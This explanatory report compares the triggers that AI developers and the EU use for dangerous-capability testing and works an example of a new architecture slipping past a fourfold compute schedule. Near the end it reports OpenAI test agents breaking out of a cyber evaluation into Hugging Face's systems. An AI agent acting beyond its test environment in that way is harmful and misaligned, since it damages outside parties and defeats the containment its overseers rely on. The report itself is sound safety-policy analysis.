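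Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. OpenAI's first draft framework, from December 2023, set the threshold at a twofold rise and added "major algorithmic breakthrough" as a separate trigger. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold rise and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

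All three companies have since moved towards triggers that depend more on judgement. The European Union has taken a mixed approach. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers of such models can meet their duties.

| Framework | What triggers an assessment | Does an architecture gain count if compute is unchanged? |
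|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months; an extra analysis for a public model "significantly more capable" than those already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | Yes, if Anthropic judges that it makes the model significantly more capable or risky |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't cover | Yes, if it makes reaching a threshold plausible |
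| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The first external release of a new frontier model, and later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Yes, once it shows up in performance |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | A full assessment before release, and lighter tests at points the developer chooses, such as dates, amounts of compute or stages of development | Depends on the points chosen |
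| EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | No, although the European Commission can designate a model on other grounds |

The EU's compute threshold can miss an efficient model. With a 2.7-fold gain in compute efficiency, a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would match an older design trained with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but only the older design would exceed the threshold.

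The newer company policies avoid that problem, but their trigger applies only once a developer knows that a model is significantly more capable, and it may not know this until it has run the tests. Anthropic requires itself to publish something at least every six months, which limits how long a gap can last.

### Fitting a new architecture into a fourfold schedule

Suppose a developer has just tested its old model, which has a loss of 2.00, and plans to test again each time effective compute rises fourfold. It then trains a model with a new architecture, using the same raw compute.

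If the compute-equivalent gain is 1.9, the new model is still inside the first fourfold interval, 46% of the way to the next test on a logarithmic scale, so no test is due. If the last test had been run earlier, when effective compute was less than half its level just before the gain, the same gain would have taken the model past the fourfold mark. If the gain is 10, the new model has 2.5 times the effective compute at which a test was due. The developer has missed that test because it never had a finished model near the fourfold mark.

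In the invented example, the central estimate of 2.7 falls inside the interval, but the high estimate of 5.1 falls outside it. When the range of estimates includes the trigger, the developer should run the test, because waiting for a better estimate of the irreducible loss would take longer.

A developer can make up for a skipped test by testing a checkpoint from the new model's training. Under the re-fitted scaling law, the old architecture would reach a loss of about 1.96 with four times the compute and 1.94 with ten times. If the developer expects the new model to finish at 1.94, it can save a checkpoint near 1.96, lower the learning rate in a short branch run from that checkpoint, and test the resulting model. This splits one large step between tests into two smaller ones before training ends.

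### Choosing between triggers

Each kind of trigger misses something.

| Trigger | Advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | Easy to record and for outsiders to check | Every gain from architecture, data or later training |
| Effective compute | Counts better methods | Gains that the developer estimates wrongly, or that affect only a few skills |
| Pretraining loss | The developer can measure it directly during training | Later training, new tools, and skills that barely affect average loss |
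| Calendar | Needs no estimate of capability | A large change between two dates |
| Capability | Closest to the danger itself | Abilities that nobody has tested or that still score zero |

The compute and calendar schedules are closer than they appear. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and better methods multiply that by the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for pretraining, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year. A fourfold rise then takes six to seven months on average. A new architecture is a problem for both schedules because it can produce several months of that growth in one training run.

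Loss is the most useful early trigger for testing a new architecture, since it responds during training. It should be paired with a capability trigger, such as a rise in the success rate on an easier version of the dangerous task. Otherwise, a design that greatly improves one skill could lower the average loss by only 0.004 nats and trigger no tests. Training after pretraining needs its own trigger, because reinforcement learning can increase the length of tasks a model can complete while pretraining loss stays the same. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which followed the company's experience with Astra, called for stronger safeguards "across all stages of the training process".

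### The case against testing too often

Testing more often can catch new abilities sooner, but it can also leave too little time for each test. A rushed test can miss an ability that a slower one would reveal, and a developer may then wrongly treat the low score as proof of safety. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its maximum interval between tests from three months to six. Its most recent tests had finished three days late because staff wanted more time to draw out what the model could do, and Anthropic judged that the extra time improved the results. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts.

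According to the same review, Anthropic had planned to build in a safety margin by showing that its models would stay below the danger level even after a sixfold increase in scale, but it found that current techniques couldn't support such predictions confidently. It considered the risk minimal at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly. If abilities do jump at certain thresholds, smooth improvement is the least reliable evidence of safety just before a jump, when a developer most needs the margin.

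Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a developer runs 20 tests at each of 10 checkpoints, and each run has a 5% chance of showing a rise that isn't there, it should expect about ten false alarms. After investigating these, staff may take the next alarm less seriously. Reusing the same questions also makes them more likely to leak into training data.

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cyber test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring. Running such tests more often would create more chances for a similar failure.

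Full tests account for most of these costs because they need skilled staff, long agent runs and realistic targets. A developer can run cheap checks much more often, such as measuring answer loss on known solutions or scoring short tasks automatically, as long as it sets the alarm threshold high enough to account for the number of checks. For the invented architecture, it could run these checks each time loss falls by another 0.01 nats and run a full cyber test once loss reaches 1.97 nats. If results on a cheap check clearly improved, it would run the full test sooner. It would repeat the full test after reinforcement learning, before letting its own staff use the model for unsupervised work.
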